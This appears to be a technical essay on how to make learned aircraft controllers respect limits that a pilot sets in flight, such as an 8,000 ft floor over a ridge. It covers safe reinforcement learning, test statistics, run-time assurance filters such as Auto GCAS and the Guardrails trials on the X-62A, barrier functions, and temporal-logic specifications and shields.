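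Many later methods train a network on recorded runs. The network learns which actions went with which totals of reward and cost over the rest of the run, so the user can then ask for a high reward and a low cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network learns to match both requested numbers, although the user wants as much reward as possible and means the cost only as a ceiling.

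A pilot can also request something that the recordings barely contain. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the results can stray from the request that grows in proportion to 1/α + 2, where α is the minimum share of recorded runs that fit the request. This factor is 12 if one run in 10 fits, and 1,002 if only one in 1,000 does. So the bound is weakest for unusually strict limits, when a pilot most needs the policy to comply. Their method adds a Lagrangian penalty and gives more weight to recordings that combine high reward with low cost. *GAS* (2026), another successor, reports that an early method of this kind broke tight limits and was too cautious with loose ones.

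*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several limits at once. The robots had to avoid collisions or boundaries while keeping below one speed and above another. A separate network for each limit estimates how much reward is realistic under that limit. Another network weighs these estimates and combines them into a single target, so that an overambitious target does not push the robot past a limit. In each of ten tasks, the policy used an average of 89 to 98 percent of the budget for the limit it came closest to exceeding. A version of the early method adapted for several limits went over budget on nine of the ten tasks, by as much as 91 percent. On a drone task, the new policy also stayed within its budgets for combinations it had not practiced.

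These 2026 results are impressive as averages, but an average of 95 percent of the budget does not show how many individual runs exceeded it. The results also leave two parts of the pilot's request untested. These policies let the user change how much cost is acceptable, but the pilot wants to change the altitude at which cost begins, from 8,000 ft today to perhaps 9,000 ft tomorrow, and to allow none at either altitude. Designers would have to make the altitude an input and vary it in training, as they do with goals.

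The experiments also set the limit at the start of each run. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), the limits do move during a run, as two obstacles close in on a simulated cart balancing a pole. But that controller blends the learned action with a separate safe action, so its results do not show that a learned policy could keep to moving limits by itself.

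### How much a clean test shows

Suppose that designers train a policy on a range of floors and it never breaks one in testing. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent flights is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

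After 3,000 flights without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Research tests are usually much shorter. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures violation rates over 100 runs by default, and if none of those runs has a violation, the true rate could still be 3 percent. The policy that dips 500 ft on one flight in 100 would complete 100 runs without a violation about 37 percent of the time.

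Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of airliner systems, such as those that would destroy the aircraft, to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Breaking an 8,000 ft floor can be catastrophic above a ridge. If each descent takes 20 minutes, 3,000 descents take 1,000 hours, so the upper bound is 3 violations per 1,000 hours, which is three million times the regulators' figure. Showing by testing alone that the controller meets that figure would take three billion flight hours without a violation, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop.

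A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could do it in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft and weather, so the engineers would need to show that the simulator included every condition that could cause a violation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an example from diabetes control in which policies that had met their limits in training broke them on new simulated patients.

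The count also applies only to the policy and conditions the engineers tested, so they have to start again if they retrain the network. Three thousand flights that stayed above a floor of 8,000 ft may show little about whether the policy would stay above 8,500 ft, just as learned policies that could turn by 30 degrees sometimes failed at a nearby angle.

### Does training have to carry the guarantee?

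No one has to rely on training alone, because a pilot does not care whether the network or another part of the system keeps the aircraft above 8,000 ft. Designers can add a safety filter, which checks each action before the aircraft carries it out and replaces any that would lead to a violation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that kept an F-16 test aircraft between an altitude floor and ceiling while its pilot tried to fly through them.

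*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues for this division of work, objecting that constrained Markov decision processes can permit rare but catastrophic failures. It proves that if a safety filter steps in only when an action would make a later violation unavoidable, the best policy trained with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the limit. In the paper's Safety Gymnasium experiments, the filtered policies had no violations during training and performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones.

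Wagner and colleagues also recommend operating their trained policies with safeguards. Training is still useful alongside the safeguards. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller that did not account for its filter kept outputting unsafe actions, and the filter's constant corrections made the system oscillate. Passengers would feel that oscillation on a descent, even if the aircraft never went below 8,000 ft.

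The proof relies on a perfect filter that does not change, and on every flight starting from a state in which the limit can still be kept. A pilot who sets a new floor in flight changes the filter, and may do so when the aircraft can no longer stay above that floor. An aircraft at 8,050 ft, descending at 1,500 ft per minute, is two seconds from a floor of 8,000 ft, which may be too late for either a trained policy or a filter to level it off.

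## Can a separate safety layer enforce the pilot's limits?

A safety filter is one form of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler system monitors a controller in flight and intervenes before the aircraft breaks a limit. Enforcing the pilot's 8,000 ft floor then depends on calculating whether the aircraft can still stay above it, and on having a maneuver that keeps it there.

### The parts of a run-time assurance system

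The nominal controller flies the aircraft most of the time. It may be a human pilot, a conventional autopilot or a learned policy. A monitor repeatedly compares the aircraft's state with the limits. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to stay within them, the system starts a backup maneuver, a known safe action such as a level turn.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes two ways a separate safety layer can enforce limits. A Simplex system switches from the nominal controller to the backup controller, so the command jumps from one controller's output to the other's. An active set invariance filter changes the nominal command gradually, and only as much as the limit requires.

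According to the tutorial, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controllers. Engineers who design the safety system separately can focus on verifying the monitor and the backup, whose behavior they can calculate. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing during design that a complex function is safe.

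### Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with an onboard terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 ft before the system recovered it.

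Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an Israeli news report, says it has saved at least that many and that Israel will soon install it on its own F-16s.

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots have to be able to fly low and maneuver hard, so the system waits until the last moment to intervene. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

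Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures, that count alone is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560. Engineers can be more confident than that because they can also calculate what a 5 g pull will do.

Auto GCAS already enforces a limit automatically, but that limit is the ground. A pilot can override the system, but in the descent over the ridge, the pilot would also need to give it a new floor.

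### From which states can the aircraft still comply?

To enforce an 8,000 ft floor, a monitor must do more than check that the aircraft is above it. An aircraft at 8,010 ft and descending at 50 ft per second has not broken the floor, but it would need an extra 3.9 g to level off in time, far more than an airliner's structure is designed for. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no limit now can make a later violation unavoidable.

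Engineers therefore look for a control invariant set, which is a set of states from which some available control can keep the aircraft inside the set forever. The states above 8,000 ft do not form one, because they include states, such as that of the aircraft at 8,010 ft, from which the aircraft cannot level off in time. Removing those states leaves a control invariant set.

Calculating the largest such set is very difficult for a system with as many variables as an aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a shortcut, which is to simulate the backup maneuver from the present state and see how close it comes to the limit:

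$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta, x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T, x)\big) \right\}$$

Here *h* is the margin to the limit, such as altitude minus 8,000 ft, and φ<sub>b</sub>(θ, *x*) is the state the aircraft would reach θ seconds after starting the backup from state *x*. The first part of the formula is the smallest margin during the maneuver. The second part, *h*<sub>b</sub>, checks that after *T* seconds the aircraft has reached a condition the backup can maintain indefinitely. If *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero or more, the aircraft can still comply.

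A barrier function turns a safe set into a rule for choosing commands. It is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, and in a simple version the filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where the dot means rate of change. Suppose *h* is the height above the floor and α is 0.1 per second. At 200 ft above the floor, the aircraft may descend at up to 20 ft per second, and at 50 ft above it, at up to 5. The permitted rate shrinks to zero along with the margin, so the aircraft never crosses the floor.

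Height alone is not a usable barrier function, because moving the controls changes the aircraft's rotation and lift first and its rate of descent only afterwards. Designers have to build that delay into the function. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to construct a filter. One could avoid other aircraft but might let its own aircraft cross a boundary, because it could not use roll to turn away.

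### Blending a command with the backup

Guardrails, the filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mixes the nominal controller's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{desired}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of margin and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The designers choose β, which determines how early the backup begins to matter.

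Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.6 g, the backup commands 1.4 g, and β is 0.01 per foot. With a margin of 500 ft, the blended command is 0.61 g, and the pilot would hardly notice the difference. At a margin of 69 ft, λ is 0.5 and the blended command is 1 g, so the descent roughly stops steepening. At zero margin, the blended command is 1.4 g and the pilot's push has no effect.

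The backup on the test aircraft was a 180-degree level turn in whichever direction was shorter. It works for altitude limits because it is level, and for a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, because it turns the aircraft back. The radius of the turn is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan\phi}$$

where *V* is the speed and φ the bank angle. At 240 knots, a 30-degree bank gives a radius of about 8,800 ft, and a 60-degree bank about 2,900 ft. The steeper turn leaves the pilot free for longer, but the occupants feel 2 g in it instead of 1.15.

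Designers thus choose how much freedom to give up for a gentler recovery. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filter designs by a related measure, the set of states in which each filter leaves the nominal controller's commands unchanged.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

The Guardrails team tested the filter with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between September 9 and 20, 2024, and published the results in 2026. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight controls. The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. The team believes this was the first time a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft had flown with a control strategy based on barrier functions.

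In every test, the filter supervised a human pilot, who had instructions to try to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load overshot them by fractions of a g |
| Floor of 18,700 ft and ceiling of 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the floor |
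| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled toward it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the geofence and stayed there |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the geofence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up at 1 to 3 g |
| Geofence, altitude and g limits | Challenged the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and altitude limits, with slight g overshoots |

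The overshoots occurred because the filter capped only the load factor it requested. This simplification relied on the aircraft approaching the requested value smoothly without passing it, but the real control system is more complicated and went slightly past. The team could have avoided this by setting the cap a little below 4 g or by modeling the control system in more detail.

The blending caused the bobbing near the floor. As the pilot pushed down, λ rose and the backup pushed the aircraft up. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's push took effect again. A stronger backup or a sharper rise in λ would have reduced the motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1. It fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling, so the filter did not hold back a pilot who was already complying. But the filter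 became active relatively far from the floor and restricted the pilot earlier than necessary.

These results are strong evidence that a filter can hold several limits at once against someone who is trying to break them. But 14 successes alone would leave a failure rate of up to 19 percent plausible, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematics. The tests also don't show how the filter would work with a learned policy, which may respond to the filter's corrections differently from a pilot. A network trained without the filter could end up in states it rarely encountered in training, such as a long flight just above an altitude floor while its own commands have little effect.

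### Filters on learned controllers

Molnar and colleagues had already tried a similar filter on a learned controller in simulation. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. Its task was to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. When the researchers put another aircraft in the simulated jet's path, the filter adjusted the network's commands for thrust, roll and load factor, and the jet avoided the collision.

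This was one type of encounter, and the network was only trying to fly straight and level. The filter's proof also assumed that the aircraft could carry out any command. Real controls have limits, and the researchers stayed within them by tuning the filter by hand. They point out that capping the commands would lose the formal guarantee. Guardrails addresses this by checking a backup maneuver that the aircraft can perform.

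*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) describes two controllers that work together continuously to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. A learned policy supplies the main commands, while a conventional controller corrects the policy's errors and limits its influence. The combination reached the target attitude from 1,000 randomly chosen starting conditions. Its hard limits apply to the control surfaces, and a pilot would have no reason to change those limits in flight.

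Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, added a filter to a learned policy that flies a small drone through simulated forests using a camera. The filter remembers obstacles for 15 seconds after the camera last saw them, enforces an altitude floor and can back the drone out along the path it came by. Lee compared the policy with and without it on the same 180 missions:

| Outcome | Policy alone (%) | With the filter (%) |
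|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| Crashed | 72.2 | 22.2 |
| Ran out of time | 2.8 | 23.3 |

The filter prevented most of the crashes, but it has no formal guarantee, and more than a fifth of missions still ended in a crash. Backup maneuvers can also be dangerous. In a trial of an earlier version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the filter was flying the drone, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera.

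### A floor that the pilot sets too late

A pilot might not think of the 8,000 ft floor until the aircraft is already close to it. Suppose the aircraft is at 8,200 ft and descending at 50 ft per second, or 3,000 ft per minute, when the pilot enters the limit. If it pulls up with a constant upward acceleration *a*, the height it loses before leveling off is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the rate of descent. An extra 0.2 g is an acceleration of 6.44 ft per second squared, so *d* = 2,500 / 12.88 = 194 ft. With half the acceleration, the aircraft needs twice the height.

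| Extra load (g) | Height lost (ft) | Time to level off (s) | Lowest altitude (ft) | Lowest altitude after a 1-second delay (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 388 | 15.5 | 7,812 | 7,762 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 7.8 | 8,006 | 7,956 |
| 0.3 | 129 | 5.2 | 8,071 | 8,021 |

At 0.2 g, the aircraft clears the floor by 6 ft. It would cover that distance in about an eighth of a second at its original rate of descent, so any realistic delay in reading the instruction, computing a response and building up lift would use up the margin. If the designers have limited the backup to 0.1 g for the passengers' comfort, the aircraft will descend at least 188 ft below the floor whatever the filter does.

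Like the proof by Oh and colleagues, the proofs for these filters assume that the aircraft starts inside the safe set, so they do not cover this case. The barrier functions that Molnar and colleagues use can follow a limit that changes smoothly over time. That could include a floor that rises by 10 ft per second, but it excludes one that appears all at once. Researchers tested user-set limits on the X-62A in April 2026.

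With the Guardrails rule, λ goes to 1 as soon as *h*<sub>I</sub> reaches zero, so the backup takes over completely, but the rule doesn't provide a way to warn the pilot when the backup can't keep the aircraft within the limit. The system already simulates the backup maneuver, so it could easily calculate *h*<sub>I</sub> for a new limit before accepting it and, if the result is negative, display "unable 8,000 ft, lowest point 7,812 ft". It should start to level off at the same time, since the aircraft descends another 50 ft with each second of delay. If the display also offered a firmer pull of 0.3 g, the pilot could decide whether staying above the floor was worth the discomfort.

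The same check works for other limits. At 240 knots, an aircraft flying straight at a new boundary one nautical mile (about 6,100 ft) ahead cannot avoid it with a 30-degree bank, because the turn radius is 8,800 ft. A 60-degree bank would leave about 3,200 ft to spare, less the distance covered while rolling into the turn. An aircraft may also be able to respect either of two limits alone but not both together. A filter can test for this by taking the smallest margin to any limit at each point of the backup maneuver, which is how Guardrails combines its limits.

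### What the guarantee assumes

A filter uses a model to predict the aircraft's motion. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Wind matters more near a ridge. A downdraft of 10 ft per second could lower the aircraft by up to 78 ft during a 7.8-second level-off, and the 0.2 g maneuver had a margin of only 6 ft.

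The team argues that simplified models are good enough in practice, noting that filters using much cruder models have protected drones and walking robots. The X-62A flights support this, since the aircraft kept to its altitude limits and geofences throughout. But certifiers would need to know how large the model's errors can be, so that the filter's designers can add enough margin to cover them.

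The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the aircraft's position. If the crew sets the altimeter 0.1 inch of mercury too high, it reads about 100 ft above the aircraft's actual altitude, so a filter using that reading to hold 8,000 ft would hold the aircraft at about 7,900 ft.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones flying crossing routes with unreliable satellite navigation. Each drone used a learned policy to choose whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and was supposed to stay at least 100 m from the others. Errors of up to 60 m in each position coordinate made the drones appear farther apart than they were.

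A barrier-function filter on the policy's actions made almost no difference, even though it assumed the worst positions consistent with the data. Zongo and Wei think this was because the filter looked only one second ahead and interrupted maneuvers the policy had learned to carry out over several steps. Giving the policy the worst-case positions as input, without filtering its actions, worked better. Close encounters fell from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02, although they rose from 0.02 to 0.08 when navigation was accurate.

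The better-performing method can't by itself guarantee a pilot a firm limit, because it works only if the policy responds well to the corrected input. The filter on actions does offer a guarantee, but that guarantee was of little use in these tests. The comparison involved only three possible actions and a policy trained without the filter, so a better-matched filter might do much better.

### Instructions that are not limits

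To enforce an instruction, a filter needs to be able to express it as a region that the aircraft's state must stay in. The pilot's floor qualifies even with its condition attached. Let *H* be the altitude and *s* the distance past the ridge, both in feet, with *s* negative before the aircraft gets there. "Stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge" then becomes

$$h = \max(H - 8000,\; s) \ge 0$$

which is true whenever the aircraft is high enough or has already passed the ridge. A veto can qualify too if the pilot makes it specific enough. "Do not make that turn" does not define a region, whereas "do not turn left of heading 090 before the ridge" does.

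"Favor a smooth ride over an early arrival" does not define one either. Designers could cap the load factor at, say, 1.2 g and have a filter enforce the cap, but the filter would still allow a flight with constant bumps just under 1.2 g. It would not distinguish between the detour and the route through cloud if both stayed within the cap. The learned policy would still choose between them, based on whatever weight it gives to comfort.

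A filter also cannot make the aircraft go to the other airport, because it can only keep the aircraft out of certain places. In Lee's results, many of the missions that no longer ended in a crash ran out of time instead. A learned policy that ignored the new destination and continued to the original airport could stay above 8,000 ft all the way to the ridge, and the filter would never intervene.

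## Can conditional instructions be written so that a machine can check them?

An engineer has to turn "stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge" into a formula by hand before a filter can enforce it. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, is a general way to write such instructions. It also covers instructions that a filter cannot enforce, such as going to the other airport. Software can then check flights against the formula, train a policy to follow it, or block actions that would violate it, although the formula may not express what the pilot meant.

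### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977, builds formulas from propositions, statements that are either true or false at each moment. Let *above* mean that the aircraft is at or above 8,000 ft, and let *past* mean that it is beyond the ridge. Three operators do most of the work:

| Formula | Meaning | In the descent |
|---|---|---|
| G *p* (always) | *p* is true now and at every later moment | G *above*: never go below 8,000 ft |
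| F *p* (eventually) | *p* is true now or at some later moment | F *landed*: land sooner or later |
| *p* U *q* (until) | *q* becomes true at some moment, and *p* is true at every moment before that | *above* U *past*: stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge |

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured values and adds time limits. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the basic forms, in which a square stands for "always" and a diamond for "eventually". With *H* for altitude in feet and time in seconds, an order to be at or below 10,000 ft within five minutes becomes

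$$\Diamond_{[0,300]}\,(H \le 10000)$$

STL can also score a flight. For a single comparison, the score is the measured value minus the threshold, as *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) defines it, and a score above zero means that the flight satisfies the formula. For "always", the score is the lowest value over the period. If the aircraft passes the ridge at time *t*<sub>r</sub>, the score for the floor is

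$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le t_r} \big(H(t) - 8000\big)$$

A flight whose lowest altitude before the ridge is 8,140 ft scores +140, and one that sinks to 7,950 ft scores −50. Engineers can use the scores to find the simulated flights that came closest to failing, which they couldn't do with only pass or fail results.

The score reflects only the worst moment. An aircraft that dips to 8,140 ft for one second gets the same +140 as one that flies the whole way at that altitude. When a formula joins two limits with "and", its score is the smaller of their two scores, so a margin of 10 knots counts the same as 10 ft unless designers rescale them.

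### Three versions of the same instruction

The formula *above* U *past* requires the aircraft to pass the ridge. If the pilot diverts to an airport on the near side, the aircraft breaks the rule even if it never descends. This version is called strong until. Weak until, written W, drops the requirement. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) defines it as

$$p \;\mathrm{W}\; q \;=\; (p \;\mathrm{U}\; q) \lor \mathrm{G}\,p$$

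so the aircraft either stays above 8,000 ft until it passes the ridge or stays above 8,000 ft for good. A third version, G(*past* or *above*), applies the floor whenever the aircraft is on the near side. The hand-written formula for the safety filter has this meaning, because it depends only on where the aircraft is now.

The three versions agree on an ordinary descent but differ on less ordinary ones:

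| What the aircraft does | *above* U *past* | *above* W *past* | G(*past* or *above*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts without crossing the ridge and is still at 9,000 ft when the check ends | Broken | Met | Met |
| Crosses the ridge at 8,500 ft, then turns back over it at 7,000 ft | Met | Met | Broken |
| Lands at a low-lying airport on the near side | Broken | Broken | Broken |

In the second case, both kinds of "until" permit a flight that could hit the ridge, because the instruction ends permanently the first time the aircraft passes the ridge. Most pilots would presumably want the floor to apply again. In the last case, no version lets the aircraft land. The pilot would have to withdraw the floor or add another condition that ends it, such as "until past the ridge or on the approach to the other airport".

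### From a formula to a record of progress

Software can convert an LTL formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton for the until formulas needs three states:

- It starts in "active" and stays there while the aircraft is above 8,000 ft and has not passed the ridge.
- It moves to "complete" when the aircraft passes the ridge.
- It moves to "broken" if the aircraft goes below 8,000 ft first.

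Strong and weak until use the same states. They differ only if the flight ends in "active", which is a failure under strong until and a success under weak until.

The automaton gives the controller a memory. An aircraft at 8,100 ft on the near side of the ridge can have the same position and altitude whether it is approaching the ridge for the first time or coming back over it. A policy that follows an until formula therefore takes the automaton's state *q* as an input and computes *a*(*s*, *q*). A display could also show *q* to the pilot, so that a floor does not lapse without the pilot noticing.

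### Training a policy on formulas it has not seen

Training a new policy for every instruction would take too long in flight, so researchers train one policy to follow many formulas. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the policy the formula as an input and rewrote the formula as the agent completed each part. They tested the method on sets of up to about 10<sup>39</sup> tasks, too many to practice one by one.

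*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses the automaton instead. It finds the paths through the automaton that lead to success and turns each into a list of steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid. For the descent, the first step is to reach the far side of the ridge while avoiding altitudes below 8,000 ft. During training, the program draws random lists and gives the policy a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for doing something the current step forbids. Given a new formula, it estimates how well the policy would do on each path and follows the path with the highest estimate.

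On 16 complex formulas in three simulated worlds, DeepLTL succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time, and LTL2Action succeeded 7 to 100 percent of the time. The tasks involved visiting, in the right order, letters on a grid or colored regions on a plane.

Two later methods improved on these results. GenZ-LTL, from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), shows the policy only the current step. StructLTL, from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), describes each step as a short logical formula and lets the policy look ahead to later steps. In *Jaxolotl* (2026), Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate rebuilt six methods in one framework and trained each ten times. The table shows average success rates on tasks that end.

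| Method | Letter grid (%) | Colored zones (%) | Robot arm (%) | Warehouse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42 | 43 | 4 | 34 |
| DeepLTL | 87 | 92 | 51 | 80 |
| GenZ-LTL, ordinary inputs | 93 | 96 | 45 | 84 |
| GenZ-LTL, hand-designed inputs | 99 | 100 | 100 | not applicable |
| StructLTL | 90 | 95 | 94 | 96 |

The hand-designed inputs reduce everything the robot senses to "things to reach" and "things to avoid". This works very well where designers can make that reduction, but they could not do so in the warehouse.

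Attending to one step at a time can also lead an agent to make a choice that rules out a later step. In one test, the agent had to choose between two one-way conveyor belts. Both led to the early goals, but only one led to the last goal, and which one varied from run to run. GenZ-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than always taking the same belt. A flight policy that considered only the ridge could likewise cross it too high and too close to the runway to land.

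Formulas unlike those in training are harder to follow. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar kinds of formulas in the colored-zone world. On the unfamiliar ones, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84 to 71 percent, and the share of runs in which it broke a prohibition rose from 9 to 13 percent. GenZ-LTL, which treats prohibitions as hard constraints during training, fell only from 98 to 96 percent and broke prohibitions in about 1 percent of runs with either kind of formula. On tasks with no end point, such as repeatedly visiting two zones while avoiding others, DeepLTL broke a prohibition in 17 to 34 percent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 4 or 5 percent.

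### Numbers, drones and what counts as true

Most of these methods treat "above 8,000 ft" and "above 9,000 ft" as unrelated propositions, so the policy has to learn each separately. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) makes the number an input. A pilot could then change the altitude floor without a separate proposition for every altitude, provided that training had covered the range.

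One of their tests comes closer to flight. A policy sent velocity commands to two simulated quadcopters that had to visit positions in space in a required order, and sometimes had to occupy two positions at the same moment. It succeeded 84.4 to 96.2 percent of the time, depending on the formula. Drones flying at random almost never occupy both positions together, so a reward only for completing a step rarely arrived. To reach these success rates, the researchers also had to reward the drones for getting closer, using scores like those of STL. They designed this extra reward so that it would not change which policy is best.

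A cockpit assistant would need many more propositions than these experiments used. An airliner's route alone can have more than nine waypoints, and StructLTL's performance fell sharply beyond nine propositions when Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate increased the number in the robot-arm task. Only the version of GenZ-LTL with hand-designed inputs maintained its performance.

All six methods also rely on a labeling function, a program that decides which propositions are true. It can calculate *above* from the altimeter and *past* from the aircraft's position, although someone must first draw the line that marks the end of the ridge. "In cloud" or "clear of the storm" would be harder to calculate. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes a system that learns the labels from raw observations while it learns the policy, and performs as well,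 or nearly as well, as it would with the correct labels. If an aircraft's labels were wrong, the automaton would move to "complete" too early or too late, and even a perfect policy would follow the wrong instruction.

### Blocking actions with a shield

Training maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula, but a 96 percent chance is not enough when the formula sets a minimum altitude over a ridge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed adding a shield, a filter that a program builds automatically from a temporal-logic formula and a simplified model of the surroundings. Like a barrier-function filter, a shield blocks unsafe commands, but it works with a list of distinct situations and actions instead of the aircraft's continuous motion.

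*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that designers typically generate a safety automaton from the formula and mark its safe states. The program then looks for situations in which some action keeps the automaton in a safe state whatever the surroundings do next.

Suppose that at each step an aircraft can climb 500 ft, stay level or descend 500 ft, and that a downdraft may take away another 500 ft. Before the ridge, the shield would treat the actions as follows:

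| Altitude (ft) | Climb | Stay level | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 8,500 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| 8,000 | Allow | Block | Block |

At 8,500 ft, a descent followed by a downdraft would take the aircraft to 7,500 ft, so the shield blocks the descent. Once the aircraft passes the ridge, the automaton moves to "complete" and the shield allows every action. The policy can still choose any allowed action, and the shield does not depend on how the network works.

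A shield of this kind can enforce weak until but not strong until. It can stop the aircraft from descending too early, but blocking a single action cannot ensure that the aircraft eventually passes the ridge.

In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In the example, the shield would fail in a downdraft of 800 ft, because the model covers downdrafts of only up to 500 ft.

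*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites later work that extends shielding to agents that see only part of their surroundings, receive observations late or work in groups. The paper itself deals with safety rules that contain adjustable values. A pilot would need this kind of shield to change an altitude floor, because a shield built for a floor of 8,000 ft does not enforce one of 9,000 ft.

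### Instructions that conflict

Two formulas can contradict each other. If one requires the aircraft to stay at or above 8,000 ft for the next ten minutes and another requires it to be at 6,000 ft or lower within five, no flight can satisfy both. Software can detect this before the aircraft acts on either one, which would let an assistant answer "unable" at once. But *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) says that checking sets of STL requirements efficiently is an important open problem, and a pilot in a descent cannot wait long for an answer.

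Other conflicts depend on the aircraft. An instruction to stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge is logically consistent with an instruction to then fly straight to a runway just beyond it, but the descent may be too steep for the aircraft. To find this conflict, the software needs a model of how the aircraft flies as well as the two formulas.

After finding a conflict, an assistant still needs a way to decide which instruction to follow. If it always followed the newest, a pilot who asked for the other airport could cancel the altitude floor without realizing it. It would avoid this by showing the pilot both instructions and asking which to follow, provided that it found the conflict early enough for the pilot to answer.

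### Formulas that no finite flight can settle

Standard LTL describes sequences that never end, so a finite flight recording may leave a formula undecided. One moment at 7,900 ft proves that the aircraft has broken G *above*, but no recording can prove that it will stay above 8,000 ft forever. A landing proves F *landed* true, but a recording that ends in the air cannot prove it false, because the aircraft might land later. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) calls a stretch of behavior a good prefix if it guarantees success and a bad prefix if it guarantees failure.

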